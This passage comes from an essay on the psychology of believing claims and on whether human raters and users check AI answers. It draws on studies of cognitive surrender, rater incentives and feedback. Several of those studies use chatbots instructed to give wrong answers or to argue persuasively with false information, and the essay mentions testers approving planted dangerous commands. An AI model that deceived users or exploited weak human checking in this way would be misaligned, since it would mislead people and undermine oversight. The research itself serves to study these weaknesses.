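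A simplified example shows how guessing can imitate Gilbert's results. Suppose that people recognise every statement and can answer only "true" or "false". Without distraction they remember half the labels, and they guess "true" for half of the statements whose labels they have forgotten. Distraction cuts memory to a quarter for both kinds of label, and people now guess "true" two thirds of the time. For 100 statements of each kind:

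| | Labels remembered | Guesses of "true" | Guesses of "false" | Correct if labelled true | Correct if labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distraction | 50 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Distraction | 25 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 50 |

Distraction has halved memory for both true and false statements. In the last two columns, the loss shows up only for false statements because lucky guesses hide it for true ones.

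The example works only because distraction makes people guess "true" at a higher rate. If they guessed "true" two thirds of the time throughout, correct answers would fall from 83 to 75 for true statements and from 67 to 50 for false ones. The fall is larger for false statements, but in Gilbert's experiment there was no fall for true statements at all. So if distraction harms memory for both labels equally, a constant habit of guessing "true" cannot fully explain the Hopi results.

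### What people remember about true and false claims

*Spinoza's error* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2013) was the first study to apply the model to this question. Participants read trivia statements from three sources: Hans, who was always right, Paul, who was always wrong, and Fritz, who was right half the time. Some participants knew beforehand how reliable each source was. If the mind tags only falsehoods, that knowledge should have helped them remember which statements came from Paul but not which came from Hans. It improved their memory for both sources about equally.

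Nobody was distracted in that study, so it could not test Gilbert's main prediction. Nadarevic and Erdfelder did so in 2019. In the first of two experiments, 65 students memorised trivia for an imaginary quiz show. While the label was on the screen, half of them also had to respond to a picture of their "mother" or "little brother" interrupting them. In the second, 86 people learned Hopi words like Gilbert's, and the interruptions were phone calls. These are the model's estimates:

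| | Trivia, no interruption | Trivia, interruption | Hopi, no interruption | Hopi, interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for "true" labels (d) | 83% | 72% | 42% | 25% |
| Memory for "false" labels (d) | 87% | 70% | 23% | 19% |
| Guesses of "true" (a) | 13% | 23% | 30% | 38% |

With trivia, interruption harmed memory for both labels, as the Cartesian account predicts. In the Hopi experiment, the raw scores looked like Gilbert's. Among statements that people recognised, interruption left correct answers at 54% for true statements but lowered them from 46% to 36% for false ones. According to the model, though, only the loss of memory for "true" labels was significant, and more frequent guessing of "true" offset that loss in the scores.

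Distraction reduced memory for "true" labels by 17 points and for "false" labels by 4, but judging by the published standard errors, the two drops are not reliably different. Any loss of memory for "true" labels still counts against the Spinozan account, because under that account there is no "true" tag to lose.

In both experiments, interruption also raised the rate of guessing "true", which is needed to fully explain Gilbert's results. The reason for the increase is less clear. One possibility is that people with a good memory expect to remember a true statement as true, so when they can't remember whether a statement was true, they infer that it wasn't, while distracted people can't draw that conclusion.

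Nadarevic and Erdfelder suggest that people tag claims as true or false when the tag will be useful. A quiz contestant benefits from knowing that an answer is wrong, but a language learner gains almost nothing from hearing that a monishna is not a star. In the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?*, the memory researcher Lisa Fazio concluded from the experiments that probably neither Descartes nor Spinoza was right. But optional tags are much closer to the Cartesian account, since they allow a claim to have no truth value.

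A Spinozan could reasonably object that the model counts an answer as a guess whenever the person doesn't remember the label, whatever made them choose "true". If untagged claims simply feel true, the model would count answers based on that feeling as guesses, and automatic belief could explain the rise under interruption. The trivia experiment makes this unlikely, because even with interruptions, people who had forgotten a label guessed "true" only 23% of the time and "uncertain" 50% of the time.

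A later experiment provides a better answer. In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) set their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data from 208 people. Participants read 60 claims about made-up brands, such as that a jam was cooked without additives. One group saw 36 claims with a "true" badge and 12 with a "false" badge, and the other group saw the reverse. The remaining 12 claims had no badge. All participants knew beforehand whether most of the tested claims had turned out true or false.

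| | Mostly true claims | Mostly false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for "true" badges | 62% | 61% |
| Memory for "false" badges | 66% | 57% |
| Guesses of "true" rather than "false" | 66–73% | 26–28% |

Neither group remembered one badge significantly better than the other, but the two groups' guesses differed greatly. People who had mostly seen true claims guessed "true" about 70% of the time, and people who had mostly seen false ones guessed "false" about as often. If people had a built-in feeling that untagged claims are true, their guesses would not reverse like this. The result also counts against a third theory that Nadarevic and Bell tested, that people tag whatever surprises them, because surprising badges made people more likely to recognise the claim but not to remember its badge.

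The study had enough participants to detect a difference in memory of about 15 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. It also involved no distraction. Nadarevic and Bell note that research on how a claim's plausibility affects people's memory of whether it was true has had mixed results.

### Memory is not the moment of reading

All of these memory tests came after people had read the claim and seen its label. They are good evidence against the library in which only fiction gets a tag, because people also store something about true claims, but they cannot show what happened in the instant before the label appeared. A person might believe a claim at first, then learn that it is true and remember having learned it, just as a librarian might assume that every new book is nonfiction and still put a blue tag on the ones somebody has checked.

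Informed guessing also explains decisions less well than quiz answers. Pantazi and colleagues found that false details influenced how people judged a criminal even without distraction, and those judgements didn't require anyone to guess whether a detail was true. The theory could be extended to say that people half-remembered a detail, assumed it was probably true and used it, but the experiments with labels don't test that. They do show that guessing can produce the same scores Gilbert found in his memory experiments, so his results are no longer good evidence for automatic belief.

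### What a forced verdict records

Someone designing a rating form needs to know whether a rater who marks an answer "correct" believes it or is guessing. Suppose a rater must mark 100 answers as correct or wrong, 90 are correct, and the rater knows enough to judge 60 of them, including 6 of the 10 wrong ones. For the other 40, "correct" is the sensible guess. The rater then gets 96 of the 100 verdicts right, but the 40 guesses contain no information about the individual answers, because the rater would have made the same guess without reading them. Four of the guesses are wrong, and nothing in the record distinguishes them from the verdicts on answers the rater knew to be correct.

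With an "unsure" option, the same rater could mark 54 answers as correct, 6 as wrong and 40 as unsure. Someone with the right knowledge could then check those 40 and find the 4 errors. A warning that many answers are wrong would be a poor substitute because, if Nadarevic and Bell's results carry over to rating, it would make the rater guess "wrong" more often without helping them tell which answers are wrong.

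When a rater is choosing the better of two answers, knowing that most answers are correct gives them no reason to prefer either one. If they can't tell which is accurate, they have to decide on some other basis, such as length or tone.

Developers would also have to decide what to do with the "unsure" answers. Dropping them, as psychologists do to compare groups, would remove the four hard errors from the example and leave only those the rater could already recognise. It could also make the labels more lenient. In Street and Richardson's 2014 experiment, which is closer to a rater's job than a test of remembered labels, the "unsure" option mainly reduced verdicts of "lie". The students also chose "unsure" more often for lies than for truths, so the answer was a weak sign of a lie.

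## What makes a reader doubt a claim

Gilbert and colleagues made up the word "twyrin", so a student who reads in their experiment that a twyrin is a doctor has no basis for doubting it. Outside the laboratory, people usually know something about the subject, the speaker or the consequences of being wrong, and any such knowledge can make them doubt a claim before anyone tells them it is false.

### Knowledge that contradicts the claim

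Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeated Gilbert's Hopi experiment with real facts. Thirty-six psychology students read 96 statements, with an interrupting tone on half the trials. Nearly everyone is sure about half of the statements, such as "Perfume contains scents" (true) and "Soft soap is edible" (false). An earlier group of students had been unsure and evenly split on the rest, such as "Krypton is a noble gas" (true) and "Toothpaste contains sulfur" (false).

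Gilbert's pattern reappeared where knowledge was weak, with the tone reducing correct answers about false statements from 55% to 45% and making no difference for true ones. The drop for false statements was smaller where knowledge was strong, from 83% to 79%, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

One objection is that anyone who knows soap isn't edible can say so in the test, whatever they believed on first reading. A second experiment partly addresses this. Thirty-eight students read familiar statements with no verdicts attached, again with a tone on half of them. They later judged 82% of these statements correctly, with or without the tone, compared with 73% of statements they had not seen before. The first reading evidently helped, and the tone did not remove the benefit. But people read a sentence faster the second time, and the students sometimes had only 1.4 seconds to answer,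 so part of the benefit may just come from faster reading.

The third experiment is more direct. Thirty-two students saw three-word sentences, one word at a time, and had to say whether the last word was spelled correctly. Answering "yes" took 744 milliseconds on average when the sentence was true and 893 when it was false. For "no" answers the gap was much smaller (682 against 729). The students weren't asked about truth, yet noticing a falsehood seems to have made it harder for them to say "yes" to the spelling. Richter and colleagues call this the epistemic Stroop effect, after the Stroop test, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" when the ink is green.

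If this interpretation is right, the Spinozan account is wrong about effort, because someone who already has the relevant knowledge can reject a claim about as automatically as they understand it. Psychologists of reading call this process validation. In Abendroth and Richter's (2026) model, described in *More than true or false*, a sentence reactivates memories that overlap with it, and the reader connects the sentence to those memories and checks whether they fit, all without intending to. According to *Validation of illustrated texts*, the check works by simple pattern matching and can miss how the details relate to one another. That may be why people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark so often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark.

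Other researchers doubt that validation is fully automatic. In *Validating the truth of propositions*, Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues (2013) had people read simple sentences and then respond to the word "true" or "false". People responded faster when the word correctly described the sentence, but only if the other tasks interspersed with this one also required true-or-false decisions. When the other tasks involved comparing sentences, both this effect and a difference in brain activity between true and false sentences disappeared. Wiswede and colleagues conclude that people check truth automatically only when they are in an evaluative frame of mind.

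This could explain the spelling experiment, since deciding whether a word is correct is a kind of evaluation. Abendroth and Richter gave people a more neutral task, saying whether the last word of a claim was blue. False claims still slowed "yes" answers by about 50 milliseconds. However, these participants had just given their opinions on the same issues, which may also have put them in a critical mood.

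The more worrying result of the 2026 experiments concerns opinions. In one of them, 50 German adults judged 56 claims about disputed subjects such as biofuels, cannabis and vegan diets for children. One false claim was that German biomass could already meet the country's whole demand for fuel. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages and treat a false claim as the signal to detect:

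| The claim and the reader's opinion | True claims judged true | False claims judged true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim fits the opinion | 86% | 60% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Reader is neutral | 78% | 46% | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Claim goes against the opinion | 59% | 29% | 0.78 | −0.16 |

Readers told true claims from false ones about equally well in all three cases, but they needed far more evidence of error to reject a claim they liked. The colour task suggests that readers' opinions affect their response before any deliberate judgement. False claims slowed "yes" answers by roughly 63 milliseconds when they went against the reader's opinion, and by 8 milliseconds when they fitted it. The evidence for that difference was borderline (p = 0.032 in a one-sided test), though Abendroth and Richter found the same pattern among 226 people whose knowledge of the relevant facts they had also tested.

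### What follows if the claim is false

Checking a claim takes effort, and often nothing depends on the result. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that the statements in Gilbert's experiments gave students no reason to check them. Nothing follows from learning that a monishna is not a star, so a student who has to guess may say "true" because somebody asserted it. By contrast, a reader who learns that "Patrick is a good father" is false can infer a good deal about Patrick.

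Sperber and colleagues point out that this fits the results of Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005). They found Gilbert's pattern for uninformative falsehoods, such as one about drinking tea for breakfast, but not for informative ones, such as one about owning a television.

Whether a claim is informative is separate from whether the reader already knows about its subject. Everyone knows that soap is inedible, so saying so is uninformative, yet distracted students still rejected the claim that it is edible reasonably well. A reader who has never met Patrick can still find it informative that he is a bad father.

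Like Gilbert, however, Hasson and colleagues told participants which statements were false. Their results do not show that people are quicker to suspect a claim because its falsity would matter. To suspect a claim for that reason, a reader has to consider that it might be wrong before anyone has raised the possibility.

### Who is speaking, and why

According to truth-default theory, people seldom consider whether they are being deceived. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine traces the idea to a graduate-school experiment in which even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious still leaned towards believing what they heard. Levine later distinguished the default from truth bias, which means choosing "truth" more often than the facts warrant. Someone who has begun to consider deception has left the default but may still show the bias.

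A motive to lie, a clash with known facts, a shifty manner, or a warning from a third party can make people suspicious. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* describes a study in which people judged statements about sexual harassment. Most of those who had no other information believed all three statements they read. Learning that the speaker had a motive to lie reduced belief, except when the statement rated highly on the criteria psychologists apply to testimony, such as richness of detail. Learning that the speaker had no motive to lie made no difference, as the theory would predict, because people had already assumed there was none.

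An experiment can itself prompt doubt. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* argues that researchers bring deception to mind when they ask about honesty, and that without such a prompt people catch almost no lies as they happen. If the same is true of AI outputs, the wording of the task matters. The question "Is this answer accurate?" brings the possibility of error to mind, whereas a request for permission to run a command may not.

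But suspicion does not guarantee better judgement. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, report that participants they had made distrustful judged both lies and truths less accurately. Distrust does seem to change how people think. Richter and colleagues describe an experiment by Schul, Mayo and Burnstein in which people saw a face they had learned to associate with false messages, and then a word such as "hollow". This helped them classify an opposite such as "full" more than it helped with a word of similar meaning. A distrustful reader may therefore be quicker to think of the opposite of a message, but that helps only if the opposite is true.

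Sperber and colleagues think that Levine's kind of theory leaves out a step. If people examine claims only when circumstances call for it, they must already be watching for those circumstances. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another enough to walk close together but also keep track of where others are going, mostly without noticing that they do. Sperber and colleagues call the equivalent in conversation epistemic vigilance. Listeners monitor whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits what they already know. Even three-year-olds seem to prefer competent, well-meaning informants.

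Sperber and colleagues argue that people can understand a claim without believing it, although understanding requires a provisional kind of trust. Suppose Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a party. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy had thought that Joan was a badly paid academic. To understand Barbara's point, he has to consider what would follow if her reply were true, namely that Joan can easily afford champagne. He can do this without believing that Joan has money. Sperber and colleagues allow that this provisional trust may make people more likely to accept a claim, which might explain Gilbert's results.

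Levine holds that people don't consider whether a message is true until something suspicious occurs, while Sperber and colleagues hold that people check every message at a low level. Everyday behaviour hardly distinguishes the two theories, since both predict that people will believe most of what they hear and doubt more when a speaker has something to gain. Experiments on validation distinguish them better. If readers notice falsehoods while judging spelling or colour, some checking happens without a trigger, but if they notice them only in an evaluative frame of mind, as Wiswede and colleagues found, Levine's account looks better.

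Levine holds that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, whereas Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are honest largely because their listeners might catch them lying.

Hugo Mercier, who helped write *Epistemic Vigilance*, has since argued in a book that people are not gullible and are more prone to reject good information than to accept bad information. Research on misinformation offers some support. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who more often rejected true information than accepted false information. Hubeny and colleagues found the same tendency with political headlines. But these studies usually ask people to judge whether each item is true, and according to Levine's theory, that question is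 enough to stop people from accepting claims by default. The studies therefore show that people can be sceptical when asked, but provide little evidence about how people read without being prompted to judge.

If some people were simply more sceptical than others, developers could hire them as raters. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) reports three studies, with 679 participants in total, that tested whether trusting people are more likely to judge statements true. The researchers first measured how willing participants were to trust others and how trustworthy they thought people were. In a later session, participants judged uncertain statements such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature". The statements appeared as plain text in the first study and in speech bubbles from supposed earlier participants in the second. The third study used witness statements in court.

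Neither willingness to trust nor the belief that others are trustworthy predicted the answers in any of the studies. Under the least favourable statistical assumptions, the evidence in the second and third studies still favoured no effect of willingness to trust by about nine or ten to one, but it was nearly balanced for the belief that others are trustworthy. Participants who expected more people to lie were also no less likely to answer "true". This is some evidence against informed guessing, although a general view of human honesty may have little bearing on a factual claim about alcohol. According to the same article, Levine and colleagues did find a link in 2024 in research on lie detection, where trusting people believed others more often but were no better or worse at telling lies from truths.

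In *When does source information help?* (2020), people were more likely to judge a statement true if it came from a competent source. The effect was much larger for uncertain statements than for plainly true or false ones, so people relied more on the source when they knew less themselves.

### Ease and repetition

People also judge claims by how easy they are to take in, which psychologists call fluency. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* lists clear type and simple syntax among the causes of fluency. Repetition also increases fluency, and most researchers explain the illusory truth effect this way.

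Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, measured the effect of repetition on perceived truth in 567 people. Participants sorted trivia statements by topic, then rated the truth of old and new statements on a seven-point scale, in sessions immediately afterwards and a day, a week and a month later. Repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14, and the gap narrowed as the delay grew. In an earlier meta-analysis cited there, the difference was a little under half a standard deviation. Béna, Rihet and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition could increase the perceived truth of conspiracy theories*, used a true-or-false task, and participants judged 79% of repeated trivia statements true, against 65% of new ones.

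Knowledge does not reliably prevent this effect. Henderson and colleagues cite studies in which it persisted when participants knew the right answer, when researchers warned them about it, and even when they were told which statements were false. Abendroth and Richter describe a related experiment by Fazio and colleagues, in which people answered easy questions, such as which ocean is the largest. Two weeks later, they read stories containing plausible mistakes about the same facts. Some then gave wrong answers to questions they had first answered correctly.

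Whether repetition makes people more likely to believe blatant falsehoods depends on how researchers test it. Béna and colleagues report that a single repetition did not increase acceptance of claims such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" when the answer scale had only a few points, but an effect appeared with more repetitions and a finer scale. In their own study, repetition raised belief in conspiracy theories only from roughly 19% to 23%. The effect may have been small because the theories were implausible, but participants had probably also heard many of them before, so one more exposure added less.

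Researchers disagree about why knowledge protects people so unevenly against false claims. In one model, people search their memory first and rely on fluency (how easy a statement feels to process) only if they find nothing. In the other, they rely on fluency first and search their memory only when a statement does not feel easy. The second model is more worrying for expert raters, because a well-written error might never prompt them to use what they know. Researchers are still testing refined versions of both models on existing data.

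*Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* (Mikell and Powell, 2022) tested whether repetition creates belief or only a feeling of familiarity at the moment of judgement, by looking at what people inferred. Some participants took a quiz that they knew contained false statements, such as "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986". Later they were less inclined to believe that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated in 2003, which is true. Familiarity cannot easily explain this, because it should make a related statement seem truer.

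The effect was barely distinguishable from zero in the first experiment but clear in the second. The false statements affected what people went on to conclude, which gives some support to the idea that reading a claim does more than leave a memory of it. But people may not have believed each statement as they read it. Someone unsure about the history of space flight might have treated the quiz statement as weak evidence.

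### A fluent answer about krypton

Suppose a rater who knows no chemistry has to score a model's answer about krypton. The answer is clear and well organised, but it dates the discovery of the gas to 1896 instead of 1898. It also says that a closed room filling with krypton is safe to work in, when the gas can suffocate people by displacing the air. The experiments on validation, informativeness, motive and repetition mostly used short, human-written statements, so applying their findings to this answer is largely inference.

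The rater has no memory that conflicts with 1896, so validation is unlikely to detect the error. The rater may know that people can suffocate in other gases, which would conflict with the claim about the room. But a rater who has heard that noble gases hardly react with anything may assume they are harmless, and the false claim would fit that belief.

Wrong safety advice could kill someone, which ought to make a rater check it more closely than a date, where an error means only that the event happened in some other year. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands suggests that danger doesn't always prompt closer checking, but the test used computer commands, not written answers.

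Motive gives a rater little reason to doubt a model's claim about krypton, since the model has no obvious reason to mislead anyone about it. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine describes truth-default theory as an account of deception between people, so extending it to software is a further inference. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out that a false statement made without intent to deceive is not a lie. The rater's view of the model's competence probably matters more than motive. If competent AI systems influence people as competent human sources do, a rater who thinks the model is good at science will rely on it most for the claims they cannot judge.

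The answer's clear prose may make both errors seem truer, though the experiments on fluency do not test long AI answers. Researchers have come closer to testing this with assertive wording, by varying it in models' outputs and measuring how it affects the errors that raters notice. Repetition could also matter when a rater compares two answers from the same model. If both give 1896, the second mention could seem to confirm the first.

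A question on the rating form about accuracy might still make the rater suspicious, but they would have to look up the date and the safety advice to find out whether either is wrong.

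## Whether people check an AI's answer

Looking up the two claims about krypton would take the rater a few minutes, and as far as the rater knows, both could be right. The rater may decide, with or without much thought, that checking isn't worth the effort.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if

p × q × L > cost

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that checking finds the error if there is one, and L is the loss that finding it would prevent. Suppose that a check takes $1 of somebody's time and finds half of all errors, and that an error costs $50 if it gets through. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a check saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 = $0.50 on average, so it is sensible to accept the output unread. If 20% are wrong, it saves $5, and skipping it is careless. The break-even point is 4%.

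The person behaves the same way in both cases, so nobody can tell from the behaviour alone whether accepting was reasonable.

The calculation changes when someone else bears most of the loss. Suppose the person checking bears only $2 of the $50, perhaps as a small risk of losing a contract. At an error rate of 20%, a check saves them 20 cents on average but costs them $1. Even if every output were wrong, a check would save them only $1, so they never have a selfish reason to check. Most raters are in roughly this position, since a bad label mainly harms the people who later use the model. The testers who approved Anthropic's planted commands were in roughly the same position.

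Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a mathematical model of this conflict. An employee can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. If the check finds an error, the employee redoes the task. The net gain from checking with effort s is

(1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

Here p_a and p_w are the chances that the AI and the employee get the task right, b is what the employee gains from success, and ℓ is what they lose from failure. C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, and C_v is the cost of checking. The chance of detecting an error, φ(s), rises with effort s, but with diminishing returns. This is the simple rule with 1 − p_a as p, φ(s) as q and the square bracket as L. The bracket also accounts for the fact that finding an error helps only if the employee can fix it, and that fixing it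 takes work.

In the paper's illustrative example, the employee gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the employer. Suppose doing the task by hand takes the employee 2.5 units of effort. If they hand it to the AI and don't check the answer, they lose 1.4 units from the lower success rate but save the 2.5 units of effort, so they end up 1.1 ahead. The employer loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate and gains only 0.75 from the saved effort, because it counts the employee's effort at 0.3 of its value, so it ends up 1.85 worse off. The employee has no bias and no misplaced trust in the AI. Huang and colleagues also show that a better AI can leave the employer worse off, because some people stop checking its answers.

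The effort needed to check an AI's answer varies at least as much as the error rate. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that this effort, more than the frequency of errors, limits where regulated firms can use AI. Copying fields out of a document takes much longer than confirming that they are right, so a tool that copies them can save time even if somebody reviews everything. A tool may save no time if the reviewer has to think through the whole decision again.

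People rarely know p, and a model's overall score is a poor guide to it. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 questions right. One guesses at the other ten and gets them wrong, so 10% of its answers are wrong. The other declines to answer seven and gets three wrong, so about 3% of its answers are wrong. Given the figures above, only the first model's answers are worth checking.

The error rate also varies between questions. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, put six questions about small visual details in films to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models often answered five of the questions correctly, but all three failed on the sixth, which asked what vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A user who has found a model reliable on films cannot tell that it is less reliable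 on this question.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on whether people accept an AI's wrong answers. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though 10 cents seems right at first.

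A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation either way. Participants then typed in whatever answer they liked.

Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot:

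| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer, if consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly, consulted or not | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The last row follows almost entirely from the first two, so it isn't really a second finding. When the chatbot was right, people consulted and followed it on about 50% of puzzles. The other 21 points of the 71% they solved must have come from the 46% of puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They therefore solved about 45% of those, the same share that people solved with no chatbot.

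The 79.8% figure also exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves. Without help, people got 54 of every 100 answers wrong. If the people who consulted the chatbot were otherwise typical, about 46 in 100 would have been right without it. Only about 20 in 100 rejected its wrong answer, so at most 20 were right. The chatbot therefore misled at least 26 in 100, which is still a large effect but much smaller than 79.8%.

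Average confidence was 11.7 points higher with the chatbot (77.0%) than without it (65.3%). Part of this increase was justified, since accuracy was also about five points higher, at about 51% averaged over right and wrong chatbot answers. But people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than the others, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors.

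### Surrender or poor checking

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person hands over one step and stays in charge of the rest. Their main evidence that people do this is that participants' accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's.

Poor checking would produce the same pattern. If everyone examined every answer carefully but spotted only one error in five, they would follow 80% of the wrong answers, and their accuracy would rise and fall with the chatbot's, as it did. The same figure would appear if a fifth of the participants checked perfectly and the rest never checked. These puzzles make poor checking likely because the wrong answer feels right. Someone may check "10 cents" by thinking about it for a moment and still accept it.

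Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) argue more generally, in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, that studies of AI advice tend not to distinguish between scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may need checking, verification is comparing it with another source, and reliance is letting it affect the decision. A person can be sceptical but not verify, or verify and miss the error. The follow rates in Study 1 measure reliance, so they are only indirect evidence of minimal scrutiny.

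Nobody told participants that half the answers would be wrong, and most people would expect ChatGPT to solve a short arithmetic puzzle. In Study 1 they earned nothing extra for a right answer, so they lost little by being wrong. Under the checking rule, a low p and an L near zero favor accepting the answer. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), their business school's account of the research, allows that deferring to a more accurate AI may be entirely rational. This makes "surrender" a less useful term, because it covers both a sensible policy and a failure to think.

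Participants who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer. Here too, both surrender and the checking rule can explain the results. The checking rule fits because people who trust AI more expect fewer errors, and skill at puzzles makes checking easier and more likely to work.

### Pay and feedback

If people accept wrong answers because checking isn't worth it, they should check more when accuracy pays. After a second study, which added time pressure, Shaw and Nave tested this online with 450 people. Some of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The last two rows here treat a wrong chatbot answer as the signal to detect, and come from the published rates:

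| When people consulted the chatbot | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| c | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Pay and feedback mostly improved sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People rejected fewer right answers, whereas suspicion alone would have made them reject more. Many participants could therefore judge the answers when they had a reason to try, and an inability to doubt explains this much less well than a decision not to check.

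Wrong chatbot answers still made people less accurate, though. Each participant also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot. People with pay and feedback, who were working harder, got that puzzle right 64.2% of the time. When a wrong chatbot answer was available, they were right 45.5% of the time, a fall of 19 points. The other group had fewer right answers to lose and fell by 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%.

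Study 3 combined pay and feedback, so it can't show which incentive mattered. Pay should raise L, while feedback should correct people's estimate of p by showing them that the chatbot is often wrong.

Marcoccia and colleagues varied pay alone. They gave people the six film questions, with advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that nearly always got them wrong. Participants could answer "I don't know". In one of the five experiments, with 812 people, some earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer:

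| | No AI, no pay | AI, no pay | No AI, pay | AI, pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

Paying people made them consult the AI slightly less often (4.9 times out of six, down from 5.4) and get more answers right, but they still almost never answered "I don't know." At these rates, people with access to the AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without it. In the next experiment, every question came with a reminder of the payment rule. The share of "I don't know" answers then rose to 8% with the AI, compared with 41% without it.

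Participants who thought the AI was more likely right than wrong had good reason to answer, even with 10 cents at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. The results are more worrying for the "unsure" button, which helps only if people feel unsure. Here, an AI's answer was enough to remove that feeling. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as an answer does on a rater's screen. Without pay, only 1% of responses were "I don't know", compared with 35% when there was no advice.

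Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback. Students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, with false information if necessary. For some students it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong every time. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student. The table gives the share of students who then switched to its answer:

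| Fifth question | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row from the AI made no detectable difference to whether students believed the fifth. The first two rows overstate how easily the AI persuaded people, because students this unsure would have changed their answer about 40% of the time by chance. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the last two rows, where students had been right and about 95% confident, yet without feedback roughly two in five still changed their answer on the AI's advice. The instructions had told them that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

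But this experiment also contains some of the best evidence against surrender. Some of the students with confident, correct answers saw only a one-line message from the AI stating which answer was right. Across all conditions, the message persuaded 17% of students, and the conversation persuaded 42%. If people simply deferred to AI, the message should have worked about as well as the conversation. The students seem to have listened to the AI's arguments and been wrongly convinced, rather than accepting its answer without thinking.

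The students also showed some ability to judge the arguments. In the first two experiments, among students who disagreed with the AI adviser on the first question, right arguments persuaded 84% and wrong arguments persuaded 57%. The adviser had no track record at that point, so the difference must come from the arguments or from what the students already knew. The difference was much smaller in the third experiment. Without feedback, however, students failed to conclude from several weak arguments that the adviser was unreliable.

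These experiments suggest that feedback does more than small payments to keep people from following a bad adviser, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Jones and colleagues point out that prompt, unambiguous feedback is probably the exception in real life. Raters are unlikely to have this safeguard, because their judgement is needed mainly when the right answer is hard to find out.

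### What people do when they check

All of this research uses people's answers to infer whether they checked the AI's. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people use AI advice that may be wrong. All 18 examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Even the verification studies often test ways to change how much people verify without measuring it directly. How often people check an AI's answers in everyday use is therefore still largely unknown.

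Surveys can help a little. *Alignment Debt* (2025) separates whether people report checking at all from how many sources they consult when they do. The distinction is useful because checking a second source takes more effort but is more likely to succeed. But people can't report the errors they failed to find, so a survey will not reveal q.

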